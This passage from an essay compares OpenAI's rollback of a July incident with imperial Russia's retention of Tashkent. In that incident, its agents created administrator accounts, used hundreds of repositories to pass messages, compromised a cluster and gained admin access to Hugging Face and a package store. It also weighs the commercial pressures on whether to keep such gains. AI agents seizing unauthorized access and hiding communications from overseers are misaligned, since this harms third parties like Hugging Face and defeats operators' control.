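OpenAI reversed its agents' gains. According to the company, in the first hours of 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also revoked credentials, began rebuilding the compromised cluster and blocked the evaluation from running. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the other available copies. It also delayed other training, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

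St Petersburg kept Tashkent, which was worth having, whereas OpenAI gave up its administrator access to Hugging Face. Giving it up was easy, because OpenAI had no legitimate use for the access and trying to keep it would have been a crime, so OpenAI deserves a little less credit than the contrast suggests.

The harder decision was what to do with the model. A company that finds a dangerous habit late in training has already paid for most of the computing power, so the same reasoning applies as for a conquered district. A model that would not have been worth training from scratch, given the risk, may look worth finishing. OpenAI quarantined a research prototype that it had never meant to release, so it gave up less. It kept working towards its next model, Astra. Agents from another model in the Astra family had regained administrator access to OpenAI's package store on 19 July. OpenAI says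 that this was a distinct model and that its later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, was different. That may be a good reason to continue, but a company with a product to launch also has an incentive to find such differences.

Commercial pressure could therefore have much the same effect as honour. A company that withdraws a model may look weak to investors and customers while its rivals carry on, and staff who have spent months on the model will not want to lose it. In this case, the pressure did not stop OpenAI from accepting what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". But this was one company's response under intense public attention, so it can't show how strong that pressure usually is.

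Crowds and newspapers at home often wanted their empire to keep a conquest, whereas the public had no stake in Hugging Face's servers. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure for a fuller account and reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the company admitted its role. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for details of the attack and $100 million in computing power to build defences (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

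Yet the attack was also publicity for OpenAI, because it showed how capable the company's models were. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the company's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". If he is right, a company can condemn what its agents did and still gain some prestige from it, somewhat as Gorchakov could complain about Cherniaev's insubordination while refusing to give up Tashkent.

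A company's closest equivalent to geopolitical risk is a victim that can sue, complain to regulators or persuade customers to leave. Hugging Face was well known and could get attention, while the hobbyists who run a quiet German wiki have much less power to make a company change its behaviour. If Anderson's pattern carries over, companies will be quicker to undo an advance when the victim is strong, and slower when the victim is weak or the agent has brought them something useful. An agent that finishes a valuable project early through unauthorized access would be a better test than the July attack, because its operator would have a reason to keep the result.
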